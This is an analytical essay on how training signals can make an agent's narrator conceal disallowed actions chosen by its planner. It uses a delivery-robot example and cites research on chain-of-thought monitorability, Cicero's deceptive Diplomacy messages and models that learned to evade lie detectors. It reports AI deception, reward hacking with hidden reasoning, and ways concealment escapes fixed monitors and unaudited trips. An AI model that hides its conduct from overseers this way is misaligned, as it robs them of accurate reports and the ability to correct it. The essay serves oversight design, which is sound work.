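# How rewarding acceptable narration can teach an AI agent's narrator to hide what its planner does

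## The parts of a planner-and-narrator agent and how training changes them

Some AI agents divide their work between two components, a planner and a narrator. The planner chooses what the agent does. It may search through possible actions, apply a learned policy (a trained mapping from situations to actions), or run a world model that predicts what each action would lead to. The narrator is a language component that describes what the agent is doing and why. An agent with both is a hybrid agent, and the narrator's text is its narration. Automated driving has many examples among its vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and instructions and output vehicle or robot actions, often with written reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers 130 driving methods that place an identifiable reasoning step, most often text,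 between what the car observes and what it does.

Developers value narration partly because a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads it to detect disallowed conduct, can check a page of text much faster than hours of sensor recordings. Problems can arise when training also scores that text. An acceptability reward is a training signal that depends on how the narration reads, whether or not it is true of the planner. An accuracy reward depends on whether the narration matches evidence about the planner obtained without the narrator. Under an acceptability reward, a narrator may learn to describe acceptable conduct whatever the planner does. There appears to be no published experiment that trains the narrator of a separate planner against a monitor, so this concern rests on measurements of related systems and on inference from how training works.

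### A delivery robot

For example, a small robot might carry parcels across a town centre. Its planner receives a map, camera images and an address, and outputs a path. Earlier training rewarded the planner for fast deliveries. A pedestrian area that is closed to robots lies between the depot and many of the addresses, and going round it adds six minutes. The planner sends the robot round the area on most trips, but sometimes sends it through when it is running late. Cutting through is a disallowed action, one that the overseers would reject if they knew about it.

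After each trip, the narrator writes a log entry, which the overseers read. If the planner cut through the closed area, the narrator could truthfully write "Crossed the closed area to save time" or falsely write "Took Mill Street around the closed area." It could also write "Delivered on time, no incidents to report," which is vaguer but would leave a trusting reader with the same false belief about the route. To find out what happened, the overseers need an audit, which checks the planner's conduct using position logs, sensors or simulation, without relying on the narration.

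Decoupling means that the narration no longer depends on what the planner does and why. A narrator that writes "Took Mill Street" after every trip has decoupled completely, and a few audits would expose it. Concealment is decoupling in which the narration specifically leaves out or misstates disallowed actions. A narrator that describes ordinary trips in correct detail and leaves out only the cuts is harder to catch, because every audit of an ordinary trip confirms the log.

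### What a reward changes

In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, a grader or a formula scores them, and an update adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving VLA that writes a short reason before it outputs a path, sets out the arithmetic for one common method, group relative policy optimization. The model produces a group of outputs for the same situation, and output *i* receives a reward *r_i*. Subtracting the group's average reward gives the output's advantage:

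*A_i* = *r_i* − *r̄*

The update then raises each output's probability in proportion to exp(*βA_i*) divided by the sum of these values over the group. *β* sets how strongly the update favours the best outputs, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the robot's narrator writes four entries for one trip and a grader marks them 2, 8, 7 and 3 for clarity. The average is 5 and the advantages are −3, +3, +2 and −2. With *β* at 0.5, the two clearest entries together receive about 92% of the push. Probabilities must sum to one, so the other two entries become rarer. Apart from the pull of the reference copy, this calculation depends only on the entries' marks. An entry's truth matters only as far as it affects the mark, so an engineer can often work out before training whether a given reward favors a false account.

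A component is frozen if the training in question does not update it. Suppose the robot's operator trains the narrator on the monitor's approval and keeps the planner frozen. The robot will take the same routes as before, however badly the entries about cuts score, because the planner's weights don't change. Training can change only what the narrator writes in the log. If the same approval score is used to update both components, training can raise it by reducing either the cuts or the mentions of them. Which happens first probably depends on which is easier to learn, and changing a sentence will often be easier than changing a route. That last point is an inference, and nobody has measured it on a hybrid agent.

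Engineers do draw such boundaries on purpose. In Alpamayo-R1, a separate network called the action expert turns the language model's internal state into a path. While the expert trains, a stop-gradient keeps its error signal from reaching the language model, so learning to produce smooth paths does not change the weights that produce text. But the language model is still trained on paths in other ways. It learns to predict each path itself, as 128 discrete symbols that follow the written reason, and a later stage of reinforcement learning combines scores for the quality of the reason, its agreement with the path and the quality of the path into a single total. A diagram with separate boxes for text and action therefore does not show which weights a given training signal changes.

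### Three ways to connect planner and narrator

In the simplest arrangement, the narrator explains an action after the planner has chosen it. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a narrator without access to the agent's internals. They record which actions the agent takes in which states and fit a decision tree that imitates it. To explain an action, they take the sequence of tests the tree applied and pass it to a language model, which writes the explanation. No part of the agent reads the explanation, so it cannot influence the action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made after the fact are not guaranteed to reflect the agent's real decision process.

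That language model received no extra training. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model to explain an agent's decisions. The prompt withholds the decision so that the explanation cannot simply restate it. This is probably the closest existing counterpart to training the robot's narrator, but the paper's aim is an explanation that reflects the underlying policy, while the robot's operator rewards a log entry that a monitor approves of.

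In a second arrangement, the narrator writes first and its text is fed to the planner. Alpamayo-R1 treats each driving moment as one sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, the written reason and the path, with each element conditioned on everything before it. In the robot's case, the narrator would write "The pedestrian area is closed, go round by Mill Street", and the planner would read that before choosing a path. Retraining only the narrator can therefore change the route even if the planner is frozen, because the planner's input has changed. The planner need not rely on the text, though. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), the action expert draws on the language model's stored internal state for the whole sequence, which includes the images, the prompt and the motion history as well as the words of the reason. Only an experiment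 can show how much weight a trained planner gives to those words.

An agent can also produce text and actions in parallel from shared layers. The driving system in *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) passes the features from one visual encoder into a language model that answers questions about the scene and explains which manoeuvre is safe. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models by editing their reasoning text and observing the path. It excludes OmniDrive because OmniDrive's planning head is not conditioned on the reasoning output. Such a system can show a passenger a sensible reason and a sensible path, both derived from the same images, but deleting the reason would not change the path. In ORION, another driving model in the study, the separation is less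 complete. Its planner does not read the emitted text, but it does read an internal planning token produced by the language model.

Shared layers make the effect of an update hard to predict, since a reward aimed at the text may also change the action. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each internal unit of Alpamayo-1.5, a successor of Alpamayo-R1, matters for writing the reason and for the path. The two rankings largely agreed through layer 21 of 36 and diverged in the later layers. Removing units that mattered little for the text left the text intact but made the path worse, while removing units that mattered little for the path made the reasoning break down.

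A similar spillover occurs in training. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared four driving VLAs with general-purpose models built on the same language backbones, using questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes. The driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower, and the paper attributes this spread largely to the design of the training rewards. Neither study applied an acceptability reward to a narrator, so they show only that text and action can disturb each other through shared weights. If the robot's two components shared layers, approval training on the log might make the robot cut through the pedestrian area less often, more often, or as often as before.

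Real systems mix these arrangements. Alpamayo-R1 writes its reason first, and it also takes reason and path from heavily overlapping machinery.

### Accurate, plausible and useful narration

Narration is accurate if it matches what the planner did and why. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is useful if producing it, or training the model to produce it, makes the agent act better. Tang and colleagues draw a related distinction for driving between whether the reasoning reflects the scene correctly, whether the action relies on it, and whether the vehicle stays safe. People tend to take one of these properties as a sign of the others, but the evidence gives little support for doing so.

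Zhang and colleagues showed that a language model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of an agent's behavior. The agent in their simulated rescue game followed one of three strategies. It cleared rubble as soon as it found any ("rescue"), explored every room first and ignored the rubble it passed ("search"), or walked a set route and ignored both rubble and victims ("fixed"). They picked moments when "rescue" and "search" would lead to the same move and asked GPT-4 for an explanation. When the agent was searching and GPT-4 was given only sample states and actions, none of its 20 explanations named the right strategy, because it treated any agent in a rescue game as rescuing. When the prompt included the chain of tests from the decision tree, 90% were right. The accurate explanation, that the agent was walking past rubble on purpose, was less plausible than the wrong one. The 29 participants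 in the accompanying study could not reliably tell false statements from true ones, and some preferred explanations that they recognized as a poor match for the agent's strategy. The sample was small and drawn from university students, but someone with many log entries to read and little time is hardly in a better position to catch such errors.

Training a model to write reasons can improve its predicted paths even if the reasons don't describe those paths. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, on difficult scenes, the average distance over six seconds between the recorded path and the nearest of six predicted paths was 0.868 metres with this training, compared with 0.994 metres when the model was trained on paths alone. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which the model's text committed to moving left or right and checked which side the path ended on. The text and the path agreed in 59 of 121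 scenes, about what chance would produce. The method may explain part of this, because many of the stated manoeuvres are nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left and returns to its lane can end up on either side of where it started. Even so, a monitor who read "left" in those texts would have learned almost nothing about which side the car would end up on.

When text helps an agent without describing what its planner does, one explanation is that the benefit arises during training. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may serve best as a scaffold during training, and *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) hypothesizes that the text is a byproduct of training and does not drive the plan. Intermediate states can help with driving even when no human can read them, as when a world model simulates possible futures in a compressed internal form. Text can also describe what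 the planner did without helping it. "Crossed the closed area to save time" is accurate, but the narrator wrote it after the robot had arrived, so it did nothing for the delivery.

Comparing whole models gives a similar but less certain result. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between accuracy on causal questions and error in predicted paths. The model with the best paths came seventh on the questions. With so few models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction (roughly −0.6 to +0.5 by the usual approximation). The result is a reason to doubt that good text implies good driving. It doesn't show whether narration is accurate, because the questions were about the scene and not the model's own conduct.

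### The finding from language models

The question about narrators grew out of a result on language models that reason in writing before they answer. Penalizing bad content in that reasoning can stop a model from mentioning its bad conduct without stopping the conduct, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports. The robot's log serves a different purpose from this written reasoning, so the result may not carry over directly.

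A language model often reaches a decision partly by writing out its reasoning, so the text carries information about the decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training as a search for the reasoning that is most useful for reaching a highly rewarded answer. A model that stops writing down a step has to do without it or carry it out somewhere else. A narrator that writes after the plan is made doesn't contribute to the decision. Results in the same study, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that this difference matters. When researchers put follow-up questions to models that had already answered, a monitor that saw only the follow-up answers gained less than one that also saw the reasoning behind them.

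Leaving the cut out of the log doesn't hinder the robot's planner, which suggests that an acceptability reward could remove the mention more easily than in a language model, where the reasoning helps produce the output. If the planner is frozen, training cannot change its conduct, so we only need an experiment to find out whether the mention disappears. That depends on what the reward scores and on what the narrator receives as input. A narrator that gets only the address and the arrival time would leave out the cut because it has no information about it, which better inputs could fix. If the narrator writes first and the planner reads the text, the robot is more like a language model, to the extent that the planner uses what it reads.

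## Listing every training signal that reaches the narrator

Whether the robot's narrator stops mentioning the cuts depends on what scores its text, and the reward function is only one of the places where a score can enter. An engineer can find the others by making a list before training starts, separately for the planner and the narrator:

1. Write down everything that changes the component's weights, and everything that chooses between its outputs or between versions of it.
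2. For each item, write down the data that the score depends on. The code that assembles the grader's input is the place to look, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered that some of their training graded reasoning text by accident.
3. Mark whether the narration is among those data, and whether they also include evidence about the planner's conduct.
4. If the narration is absent, check whether the signal still updates weights that write it.

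A training signal that uses the narration as input is not necessarily harmful, since even an accuracy reward is computed by comparing the log entry with the robot's position data.

### Scores that judge the text

The clearest case is a monitor's penalty, which reduces the narrator's reward for each entry the monitor flags. Overseers' ratings and automatic graders for tone or safe content work the same way. Even if a grader that rewards a "professional" tone has nothing to do with route violations, an admission that the robot ignored a sign could still get a lower score.

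Language models that reason in writing give some idea of how far such a penalty can go. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to write programs that passed the visible tests while its reasoning escaped a monitor. They then chose a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the programs that had cheated the tests and wrongly flagged 2.9% of those that had not, so it was more likely to flag an honest program than a cheating one. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the figures are an extreme case and provide little evidence of how often training produces such a model.

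Raters can also score the narration without meaning to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people who rate a model's answers may also see its reasoning. The reasoning can sway their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings carries the preference into the model's training, even when that training doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly. The robot's overseers, for example, might rate whole trips with the log open on the same screen. The log would then affect their ratings even if they were asked only about the delivery.

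### Signals with no monitor in them

A length penalty scores the text without judging its content. Anwar and colleagues applied one to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, for 200 training steps. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it. The combined score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps and to 3.480 after 200. On two other sets it fell by 0.24 and 0.09 points in total. These losses are modest and come from one judge's ratings, but they occurred without any reward for hiding information. In the robot's log, explaining an unusual route takes extra words, so a reward for brevity would probably remove the explanation early.

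Imitation is another such signal. A narrator usually learns to write by copying human text, and each update makes the words people wrote more likely. Suppose the operator trains the narrator on old logs from human couriers. Couriers who took a shortcut through the pedestrian area had good reason not to write it down, so the narrator learns to leave it out before anyone rewards it for that. Human-written explanations of driving can have the same gap between what people did and what they reported.

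Rewarding a different text can also change the log. The robot's narrator might write both the monitored log and a short message to the customer, with customers rating only the message. Those ratings still update the weights that write the log, so if customers prefer cheerful messages with no mention of trouble, the log may become cheerful too. Korbak and colleagues make the general argument for language models, which use some of the same weights for their reasoning and final answers. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in experiments that supervising only a model's outputs can make its reasoning obscure, and that the effect carries over to other tasks. Using separate weights for the two texts would stop ratings of the message from changing the log in this way.

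### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The pull of the reference copy, which limits how far a model changes during reinforcement learning, is easy to leave off the list because it looks like a technical safeguard. Engineers call it a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives an estimate for each token (a word or part of a word). With *λ* for the strength of the penalty, it is

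penalty at token *t* ≈ *λ* [log *π*(*y_t*) − log *π*_ref(*y_t*)]

Here *π*(*y_t*) is the probability that the model being trained gives the token, given everything before it, and *π*_ref(*y_t*) is the reference copy's probability for the same token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the text, but the penalty applies at every token, so the penalty reaches the narration even if the reward depends on something else.

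Suppose *λ* is 0.02 and the narrator has learned to write "Crossed the closed area to save time" after nearly every cut, while the reference copy would write it one time in a thousand. The penalty is about 0.02 × ln 1000, or 0.14. For a bland entry that the reference copy would write half the time, the penalty is only 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.01. The difference is small, but if no other score separates the two entries, training will move the narrator towards the bland one.

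In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported preliminary experiments in which something like this happened to language models. They gave open-weight models programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The prompt described flaws in the test system and asked the models not to exploit them. Only passing the tests earned a reward, and the models learned to cheat. The researchers trained Olmo-3-32b with and without the penalty, keeping everything else the same, using three random seeds. With the penalty, the model's reasoning was consistently less faithful, meaning it more often failed to match what the program did. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32b, often cheated without saying so even when there was no penalty, and with the penalty it did so nearly every time. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total training loss.

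The researchers explain the unfaithful reasoning by noting that the tests score only the program. If a model can find the cheat without writing about it, mentioning the cheat adds no reward and incurs some penalty. To check this, they applied the penalty only to the program. Unfaithful reasoning became about half as common but did not disappear, so the penalty on the reasoning is probably not the whole cause. When they deducted 0.5 for a mismatch, against a reward of 4 for a successful cheat, the reasoning became faithful again. However, those models and the ones trained without a penalty did worse on separate tests of misaligned behavior, so open reasoning about cheating may also have a drawback.

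There are several reasons for caution. A language model judged which reasoning was unfaithful, which is hard to do when a text mentions a cheat only indirectly. The same few cheats worked on every problem, so they were easy to use without thinking. Some training methods also have no such penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe for training reasoning models, omits it on the grounds that these models need to move far from their starting point. It is not publicly known how many commercial developers do the same.

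The robot meets one condition for the effect by design, because its planner finds the shortcut without any help from the log. But whether the penalty makes the narrator more evasive depends on the reference copy. It would do so if the copy was trained on the couriers' evasive logs, but if the copy described cuts truthfully, the penalty would protect the log by countering a monitor's pressure to leave them out. An engineer can find out which case applies by asking the starting narrator, before any reinforcement learning, to describe some trips with known cuts. Nobody has yet run the comparison on an agent with a separate planner.

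### Cicero's planner, messages and filters

Selection can shape text even when no weights change. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is probably the best-documented agent in which a planner directs a language component and the developers select what that component sends. Seven players negotiate in private, with no binding promises, and then submit their moves simultaneously. Cicero's machinery is close to the robot's, but its messages are not a log in the robot's sense because it wrote them to rival players rather than to overseers.

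*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero's planner and dialogue model work together. The planner predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chooses Cicero's moves. The moves it plans for Cicero and for the player Cicero is writing to form an intent. The dialogue model writes a message based on the intent, the board and the conversation. The planner recomputes the intent after every message Cicero sends or receives, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays its own moves from the latest intent. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

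Cicero's dialogue model learned entirely by imitation, from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games. To make it follow an intent, the team labelled each message with the moves it implied. They got these labels from a model that predicts moves from conversation, trained after discarding the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. Experts judged that 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 game situations fitted its plan, compared with 76% for a model given only the conversation. Hostile intents were harder because people who plan an attack rarely tell the victim, so the model had few honest examples to imitate.

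Cicero's messages then passed through several filters meant to "reduce nonsense, maximize value, and ensure consistency with our intents", according to Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022). Sixteen classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages.

The consistency filter dropped any message that would lower the probability of Cicero's intended moves, as estimated by a model that predicts moves from the conversation. On 1,013 messages labelled by experts, it caught 65% of those that contradicted the intent and dropped about 24% of messages overall. The 65% figure is very uncertain because only 20 messages were contradictions, of which the filter caught 13. The team had also set the filter's threshold on the same messages.

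Bakhtin and colleagues added the value filter because a message that follows the intent can reveal an attack to its target. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter estimated how the recipient would respond and how well Cicero's planned moves would then turn out. If these estimated values differed enough, which happened roughly 15% of the time, the system discarded the three messages with the lowest values and chose at random among the rest that had passed the other filters. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts who had a preference favoured the kept message over the discarded one 62% of the time.

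Neither filter checks whether a message gives its recipient a true picture. The consistency filter tends to reject messages that deny the attack, and the value filter tends to reject messages that announce it, but a friendly message about something else can pass both. This follows from the filters' design, and the paper does not count how many such messages Cicero sent. The robot's "Delivered on time, no incidents to report" is the same kind of message.

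Researchers disagree about how honest Cicero was. Bakhtin and colleagues call it "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior in AI systems, reports what it calls premeditated deception in transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes an earlier, general defence by Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", although "sometimes it changes its mind". *AI Deception* argues that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero approached England only after it had planned the betrayal with Germany.

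The order of the messages is strong evidence but not proof, because a planner that recomputes after every message could have dropped the invasion and then returned to it. Only a record of its intents at each moment would show whether it did. The defence also covers less than it seems to. The planner chose moves only for the current turn. The intended moves for later turns came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year wasn't based on a plan. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. And a message can match the current plan while leaving out the hostile part.

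The survey describes another false message, unrelated to any plan. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner handles only moves on the board, so the message most likely came from imitating human players, who make such excuses.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure deception and persuasion directly. They ran 24 games that mixed Cicero with people, and Cicero won 20. An automatic detector that compared players' promises with their actions found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, against 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Cicero's attempts to persuade a person to change a move succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts with each other. Yet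 people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. The human players knew a machine was playing and often recognized it, which may explain some of the suspicion.

Cicero's low rate of broken commitments is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Only about half of the messages the detector flagged were real cases, so the comparison with people holds only if the detector was wrong equally often for both. More importantly for the robot, the detector only catches moves that contradict a message. It misses attacks that Cicero never mentioned, and the value filter would tend to produce such attacks.

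### Selection as optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is the push towards whatever scores well that comes from repeated training updates or selection. It can be applied through gradients, which determine the direction each weight moves in an update, or by choosing among finished texts. Suppose the robot's narrator is frozen and truthfully mentions a cut in 90% of its drafts. For each trip, the operator has it write 16 drafts and publishes the one that the monitor scores highest. If the drafts vary independently, the chance that at least one leaves out the cut is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If the monitor scores such drafts highest, the overseers will read a log that omits most of the cuts, even though the narrator reports them in most of its drafts.

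Unlike training, this kind of selection cannot produce an entry that the narrator would never write, and its effect ends when the operator removes the filter. But if the operator later trains the narrator on the published entries as examples of good work, the narrator learns to make the same omissions.

People apply the same pressure when they choose between versions of a system. Imagine that an operator has 20 saved versions of the robot. Twelve cut through the pedestrian area and report it, five cut through and don't report it, and three have stopped cutting through. The operator releases one of the eight that raised no alarms. This raises the chance of releasing a version that has stopped cutting through from 15% to 37.5%, so the alarms were informative, but it also raises the chance of releasing one that conceals its cuts from 25% to 62.5%. If the planner had been frozen, and all 20 versions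 therefore cut through at the same rate, every version that raised no alarms would be concealing its cuts. In both cases, the operator selected the narrator because it raised no alarms, even though no gradient passed from the alarms to the narrator.

Choosing once among versions of the narrator is a weak push compared with thousands of updates, because the choice is limited to versions that training happened to produce, while each update can move the narrator further toward silence. The difference shrinks as people repeat the choice. An engineer who rewords the narrator's prompt until the alarms stop is running a slow search by hand, and may not think of it as training.

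Even well-meant repairs can gradually have this effect. Korbak and colleagues suggest, without measuring it, that when developers read a model's reasoning to find and fix flaws in its training tasks, they may put "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning across successive training runs. In the robot's case, overseers who read about a cut would correct the map, and that cut would stop. Cuts that never appeared in the log would survive each round of corrections, so the remaining cuts would increasingly be those the narrator does not report. The corrections would still help, since the robot would cut less often.

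Developers have to release some version, so they cannot avoid selection, but they can keep one measure out of every choice. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can still measure alignment. For the robot, the measure kept out could be a position audit. If the operator also used the audit to pick the release, the audit would be a good basis for the choice but a less independent check on the result.

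### The list for the delivery robot

The table assumes that the planner and narrator have separate weights and that the narrator writes its log entry after the trip. The same narrator also writes the message to the customer. The effects in the last column are inferences from how each signal works, since nobody has measured them on such an agent.

| Signal | What it changes | What the score depends on | Is the log among the data? | Probable effect on an entry about a cut |
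|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for fast delivery | Planner's weights | Clock and arrival position | No | None on the text, though it encourages cuts |
| Imitation of couriers' old logs | Narrator's weights | Match with the words that couriers wrote | Yes, as the text to copy | Omission, if couriers left out their own shortcuts |
| Monitor's penalty | Narrator's weights | The log entry alone | Yes | Omission or a false route |
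| Overseers' trip ratings | Narrator's weights | Arrival time, plus the log on the raters' screen | Yes, unintentionally | A more reassuring account |
| Tone grader | Narrator's weights | The log entry alone | Yes | Softer wording, perhaps omission |
| Length penalty | Narrator's weights | Number of words in the entry | Yes, but only its length | Loss of the route and the reason for it |
| Customer's rating | Narrator's weights | The message to the customer | No, but the same weights write the log | Possible spread of a cheerful style to the log |
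| Drift penalty | Narrator's weights | Probability of each token under the starting copy | Yes | A pull towards whatever the starting copy wrote about cuts |
| Best of 16 drafts | Which entry the overseers read | Monitor's score for each draft | Yes | Replacement of a truthful draft by a bland one |
| Rewording of the narrator's prompt | Narrator's instructions | Number of alarms in trial logs | Yes | Omission, found by trial and error |
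| Choice of version to release | Both components | Number of alarms in trial logs | Yes | Fewer cuts or fewer mentions, which the alarms cannot tell apart |

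## Checking whether the reward pays for a false account

An engineer who has listed the signals that reach the narrator can work out before training whether, added together, they pay for a false account. For each kind of trip that the planner produces, the engineer compares the best-scoring accurate entry with the best-scoring entry of any kind. An entry is accurate for this purpose if a reader who trusts it ends up with a true belief about the route. "Delivered on time, no incidents to report" therefore fails for a trip through the closed area, even if a lawyer could defend every word of it. For planner behavior *b*,

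gap(*b*) = highest reward for any entry − highest reward for an accurate entry

If the gap is positive, the reward conflicts with accuracy, and the narrator gets that much more reward by being inaccurate. Kaufmann and co-authors (2026) propose a similar classification for rewards on the written reasoning of language models.

A gap of zero doesn't show that the reward favours the accurate entry, because a false one may score equally well. A reward for correct spelling, for example, gives both the same score, so weaker signals such as the drift penalty determine which one the narrator writes.

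Suppose the only signal is a monitor that deducts one point from any entry that mentions crossing the closed area.

| What the planner did | Best accurate entry | Its score | Best entry of any kind | Its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went round the area | "Took Mill Street around the closed area" | 0 | The same | 0 | 0 |
| Cut through to save time | "Crossed the closed area to save time" | −1 | "Took Mill Street around the closed area" | 0 | 1 |
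| Crossed because police had blocked Mill Street | "Crossed the closed area on police instructions" | −1 | "Took Mill Street around the closed area" | 0 | 1 |

The trip made on police instructions broke no rule, but the monitor flags it because of the wording of the account. False alarms therefore also create a conflict, and they teach the narrator to hide conduct that nobody would have objected to.

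The comparison has to use the total reward. If the operator adds 0.4 points for a route that matches the position log, the accurate entry about a cut rises from −1 to −0.6 while the false entry stays at 0, so the narrator still earns more by lying. The accurate entry would score higher only if the bonus were above one point.

### What silence earns

For example, a frozen planner might cut through the pedestrian area 100 times in 1,000 trips (episodes, in reinforcement learning). An honest narrator reports 90 of these cuts. If the reward subtracts one point for each report, this narrator loses 90 points, or 0.09 per trip. A narrator that never mentions a cut loses no points, so it scores 0.09 points more per trip. As training moves the narrator towards silence, the number of reported cuts falls from 90 to 0, but the robot still makes 100 cuts.

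If the operator had repaired the planner instead, the alarms would also have fallen from 90 to 0. With a monitor that flags every reported cut and nothing else,

alarms = trips × share of trips with a cut × share of cuts reported

The alarm count is the number of cuts the planner makes multiplied by the share the narrator reports. A fall to 45 could mean that the planner now makes 50 cuts and the narrator reports 90% of them, or that the planner still makes 100 and the narrator reports 45%. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of AI agents that cheat at their tasks. In the model, after developers penalize detected cheating, the share of flagged episodes can drop because the agents have switched to cheating that the monitor misses. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a code-generation case in which researchers used a simple word-based monitor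 as a penalty. The monitor's scores fell while the cheating came back, and another monitor not used in the training still flagged most of it.

An average gain of 0.09 points can still teach the narrator to stay silent, because the gain comes entirely from trips with a cut. On the 900 ordinary trips every draft scores 0, so no draft has an advantage. Suppose the narrator writes four drafts about a trip with a cut, and three of them admit it. The average score is −0.75, so the silent draft has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Rarer cuts would mean fewer such updates, but each one would favour silence just as strongly.

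### When audits make reporting pay

Now suppose the operator audits a randomly chosen fraction *q* of trips and deducts *α* points for each concealed cut that an audit finds. Concealing a cut costs *αq* points on average and reporting it costs 1, so reporting pays only if

*αq* > 1

With audits on 5% of trips, *α* must exceed 20. If the position log shows only 80% of the cuts an auditor looks for, *α* must exceed 25.

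The effort of writing also counts if the reward charges for it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a proposer that gains *V* if a reviewer accepts a non-compliant action and loses *L* if the reviewer catches the false account, which happens with probability *p*. *C* stands for what an account costs to produce. From the payoffs in the paper, honesty is at least as good when

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *C*(honest) − *C*(false)

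The paper reverses the two costs, which does not follow from its own payoffs. The robot's truthful entry about a cut needs extra words. If a length penalty takes off 0.2 points for them, the condition becomes *αq* > 1.2, and at 5% the deduction must exceed 24.

These sums assume that the narrator cannot influence which lies the operator catches. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how much this assumption matters. Language models were trained with a score of 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie that a detector caught and 2 for a lie that it missed. If the detector caught a random fraction *d* of lies, a lie would score 2 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the truth once *d* passes one third. Yet models that could explore during training still lied on most questions at detection rates up to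 about 70%. The likely reason is that a fixed detector misses the same kinds of lie every time, so a model can learn to tell only those and score 2 for each. Similarly, if the robot's operator audits only daytime trips, a narrator that can see the time of day can report cuts by day and conceal them at night. No value of *α* prevents this, because the audit rate for night trips is zero.

A larger deduction can also fail to strengthen the update, because many versions of group relative policy optimization divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the operator audits whole trips, so that the result applies to every draft about a trip. Honest drafts score −1 on every cut, while silent drafts score −*α* on audited cuts and 0 on unaudited ones. After division, a given mix of drafts produces the same advantages whether *α* is 21 or 2,100. The one audited cut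 in twenty then pushes the narrator towards reporting, and the other nineteen push it towards silence with equal force. This follows from the arithmetic, though nobody appears to have tested it on a narrator. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids the problem, as long as no later step caps the size of the update.

Keeping up the audits is a problem of its own. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe a game between a solver, which may misbehave, and an auditor, which pays for every check and earns something for every catch. The solver's margin for behaving well has the same form as the robot's:

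margin = audit probability × (reward after a good verdict − reward after a bad one) − gain from misconduct

As the solver improves, the auditor catches less misconduct, and checking is no longer worth the effort. Once the auditor checks less, misconduct becomes advantageous again. In the basic model the two sides never settle into stable behavior, and heavier penalties lower the audit rate at which the incentives balance. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards during training. The robot's operator could fall into the same cycle even if the auditors aren't trained. After months of clean audits, a manager might cut the audit rate from 5% to 2%. With *α* at 30, the expected penalty for concealment would drop from 1.5 points to 0.6, and silence would become the better choice.

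### When the planner learns as well

A planner that also learns from the total reward can instead avoid the deduction by not cutting through. Suppose a shortcut adds Δ points to the task reward. The agent can stop taking it and lose Δ, report it and lose 1, or conceal it and lose *αq*. Training favours whichever option loses the fewest points. The table uses audits on 5% of trips, with *α* at 10 or 30.

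| Value of the shortcut, Δ | Expected cost of concealing, *αq* | Cheapest if both components learn | Cheapest if the planner is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Stop | Conceal |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Stop | Report |
| 2 | 0.5 | Conceal | Conceal |
| 2 | 1.5 | Report | Report |
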